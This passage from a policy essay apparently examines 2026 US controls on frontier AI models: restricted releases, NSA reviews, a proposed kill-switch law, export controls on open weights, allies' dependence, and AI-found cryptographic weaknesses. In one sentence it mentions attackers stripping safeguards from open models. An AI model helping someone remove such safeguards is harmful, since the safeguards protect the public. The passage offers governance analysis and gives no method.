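OpenAI was the first to accept something close to this after the shutdown. In late June it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the restriction, which it called a short-term step towards wider release. OpenAI released the models to the public after the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, cleared them.

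In September, OpenAI said its next model, Astra, had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This kind of limit avoids the main fault of the June letter, because a developer can vet a few hundred testers one by one and the public can still use the model for everything else.

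The reviews may be less voluntary than they sound. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime but names none of the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the government had good reasons. Companies that saw Anthropic lose its two best products overnight also have a strong incentive to submit their models for review.

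The AI Kill Switch Act, which two representatives introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow or shut them down, and would give the Secretary of Homeland Security explicit power to order them to do so. A law requiring licenses for model weights could run into free-speech objections. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building constitutional protections into such a law, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

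### The NSA as reviewer and user

The NSA has its own uses for the models it reviews. It already had access to Mythos Preview in the spring, and press reports said it was preparing Mythos for offensive operations.

The public evidence confirms an interest in offensive AI and, through Axios' reporting, the NSA's access to Mythos, but not the use of Mythos in an operation. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, Brigadier General Reid Novotny discusses putting AI into both offensive and defensive operations. He is the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, the military force that shares the NSA's headquarters. Novotny said Cyber Command would use the strongest models available, even a Chinese one if its operators wanted it, and would never deploy a tool without human oversight. He didn't say that Cyber Command or the NSA was using Mythos to attack anyone.

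Even the confirmed part weakens the government's position as a neutral regulator. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, yet the NSA, which is part of that department, was soon using its model. A 30-day review could also give the agency a month of sole access to a tool for finding flaws. Organisations patch slowly, so flaws the NSA found during a review could remain exploitable well after the model's release. No public evidence shows that the agency uses reviews this way. Requiring every flaw found during a review to go straight to the equities board or the software's maker would remove the temptation to do so.

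### Models that anyone can download

The June letter could apply only to a company that had kept its model's weights private. The January 2025 rule, later abandoned, had the same limit. It exempted published models because, as Reddie notes, nobody can contain their distribution. Export law also exempts public exploits. A developer could therefore avoid needing a licence by publishing its model, which would make it available even to the buyers the rule was meant to exclude.

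*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware is the obvious one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes of memory if each takes half a byte. A home computer has far less, so a user needs to buy several expensive data-centre chips or rent them from a cloud company. A government could require cloud companies to identify large customers and look for signs of hacking. This would hinder criminals and amateurs more than states, which can buy or smuggle enough chips to run a model.

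Washington could also require a licence before an American developer publishes a model's weights. That would do little by itself, because most of the capable open models are Chinese. Hedlin cites a British estimate from July that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. He wants the United States to build safer open models so that the world depends less on China's. This might give honest users better options, but an attacker could strip the safeguards from an American model too.

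China's government could restrict those releases at the source, but it hasn't settled on a policy. In July Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi next called for keeping AI secure and controllable, and that Chinese rules give development and security equal weight. If someone used a Chinese open model to attack Chinese companies, the balance might shift toward security. Beijing would then have its own reason to withhold weights, which is a better basis for an agreement with Washington than a promise about what either side's hackers will do.

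A U.S. ban on the models, which the administration was reportedly considering in July, would not stop foreign attackers from using the copies they already have. It would, however, leave the next American company in Hugging Face's position without a model to use when commercial models blocked its requests.

### Countries that depend on American models

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, consider how the June letter affected the countries it cut off. Businesses and government users in allied states lost access to the models without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. The French president said that European governments couldn't build on systems that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that if attackers use frontier models and a country's defenders can't, that country is in the same position as a poor organisation with old software, however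 good its engineers are.

They concede that the danger lies mostly ahead, since a country can correct the basic failings behind most break-ins without a frontier model.

Control over access to AI models gives Washington leverage over its allies, much as licensing Pegasus did for Israel, but this leverage shrinks as Washington uses it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to models with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe was an ally and Washington offered assurances.

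Something similar began within weeks of the June letter, when the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to a commentary in *Lawfare*. The commentary predicts that the lost trust will be hard to rebuild.

Few countries can afford to build their own AI models the way Europe built Galileo, its own navigation system. Woodward and Rogoyski think that almost no country can train models at the leaders' pace. They recommend a mixture of cheaper protections, including negotiated guarantees of access, domestic computers to run models trained by others, regional pooling and a reserve of open models. The reserve is vulnerable because China could stop publishing open models. A country would still have the models it had already downloaded, but they would fall further behind the newest ones each month.

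They also recall the American attempt to control encryption in the 1990s, when the government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers shared free encryption software, and the government had given up most of the controls by 2000. This is a good precedent for open weights, which are as easy to copy as that software. The precedent fits hosted models less well, because a programmer abroad could write an encryption program from a published paper but can't rebuild Mythos from one.

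### Restricting models or helping defenders

Aspen Digital makes the broadest case against restrictions. It argues that restrictions lose their effect as open models catch up, that attackers will use unmonitored models, and that the government should get better tools to the operators of power, water and hospitals. Defenders already have some advantages, such as lawful access to their own networks and far more people. Many lack the experience to judge a model's output, so Aspen Digital wants training and tested examples along with the tools.

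Its argument understates how much a delay could help defenders. If open models are four to seven months behind, keeping a closed model away from attackers gives defenders that long to fix the flaws it finds, though they may not be able to fix them all in time. By 22 May, about six and a half weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. At that pace, patching all 530 would take about 46 weeks, which is longer than seven months. The true pace is uncertain, because some reports were only days old and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

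On these figures, restricting a model mostly postpones the attacks unless maintainers also get help. The restriction still matters, because without it even maintainers who had help would be racing attackers from the first day. So far the government has sent a letter but has not paid for the thousands of engineers needed to help maintainers.

### The dispute over cryptography

In late 2026 the debate shifted from flaws in programs to flaws in the mathematics behind encryption. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on problems that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from a product hundreds of digits long. Anyone who had such a method could read messages or forge signatures that rely on the problem.

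AI models had been getting better at finding such methods. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most common cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was nearly ideal because the world was already replacing older algorithms with post-quantum ones, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

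VandeHei reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 2 December three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The same day, the NSA (2026) urged owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up the move to post-quantum algorithms.

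A day later *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises the story and notes that neither side had confirmed it by 4 December. VandeHei then reported that the administration had asked for a pause, partly because it feared China would steal the results, and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The evidence for the request therefore comes from press reports, and its exact terms are unknown.

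On 4 December, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, responded to the idea of a pause with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a dangerous result, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptographers trust an algorithm only after many people have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is the standard view in her field.

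The next day OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks on common cryptography. They cited Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries, and didn't mention a pause.

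Two American companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which supports Goldwasser, since a Chinese laboratory may not be far behind. The best argument for a pause is that thieves can't steal a method nobody has worked out. The Shadow Brokers stole exploits that the NSA had already written. A pause of a few months might also help, but only if defenders used it to replace the weak algorithms.

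Outsiders can't judge how urgent this is. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, had named no algorithms and given no technical details. As he understands it, the people who know are sworn to secrecy. Without those details, a bank can't tell which of its systems is weak and should be replaced first.

### Whether mathematical flaws last longer

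A programmer's mistake affects certain versions of one product, whereas weaknesses in an algorithm, which the companies say "have always existed", affect every program that uses the algorithm correctly. This difference matters at each stage of an exploit's life.

| | Flaw in a program | Flaw in a widely used algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy | A patch from one maker | A new algorithm in every product and at both ends of each connection |
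| Time to install it | A median of 43 days for dangerous flaws | Years; government deadlines run to 2035 |
| Traces of use | Often some on the victim's machine | None there, if the attacker only reads intercepted messages |
| Effect of the remedy on stolen data | None, but the attacker had to break in first | None, and the attacker needs only an old encrypted copy |

NIST published the first post-quantum standards in 2024 (Parekh, 2026, *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*), which leaves 11 years to adopt them before the 2035 deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own transitions by mid-2027. The NSA warns that some devices may be unable to update the algorithms they use to check their own basic software, so their owners would have to replace the hardware.

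The agency also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple test for this danger. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the years until its owner has changed algorithms, and z the years until a rival can break the old one. The owner has a problem if

x + y > z.

Suppose a foreign ministry's cables must stay secret for ten years, it will take four years to change encryption algorithms, and a rival will be able to break the old one in eight. The last cables sent under the old algorithm must stay secret until year fourteen, so the rival will be able to read copies of them while they still matter. No patch can protect cables the rival has already copied, but if the ministry changes algorithms in one year, it will send only one more year of vulnerable cables instead of four.

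A mathematical break would also make a better threat than an ordinary exploit. A state could prove it had one, without revealing the method, by decrypting a message its rival had chosen, and the rival would need years to change all its systems. But the rival would start changing them, and so would everyone else. The state's own networks probably use the same algorithms, so they would be vulnerable to anyone else who found the method.

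Secrets of this kind have sometimes lasted a long time. IBM's researchers knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers, differential cryptanalysis, and kept quiet about it after talking to the NSA. Academic cryptographers published it around 1990, about 16 years later, which is more than twice the average life of the exploits in the RAND study. An attack can also remain dangerous for years after it is published. Researchers showed how to break MD5, an algorithm for verifying files, in 2004, yet in 2012 the spyware Flame used a weakness in it to forge a Microsoft signature. Microsoft withdrew the certificates involved within about a week of Flame's exposure, closing that route as fast as it might have fixed an ordinary flaw.

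These two cases are famous because the secret or the flaw lasted, so they are weak evidence of how long one usually lasts. They also come from a time when only a few hundred people in the world could do the work. The 2026 weaknesses had existed since mathematicians first wrote the algorithms down, and then two companies found some within months. If other laboratories' models can do the same, others may discover a government's secret method within a year, but old devices and recorded messages will stay exposed to it for much longer.
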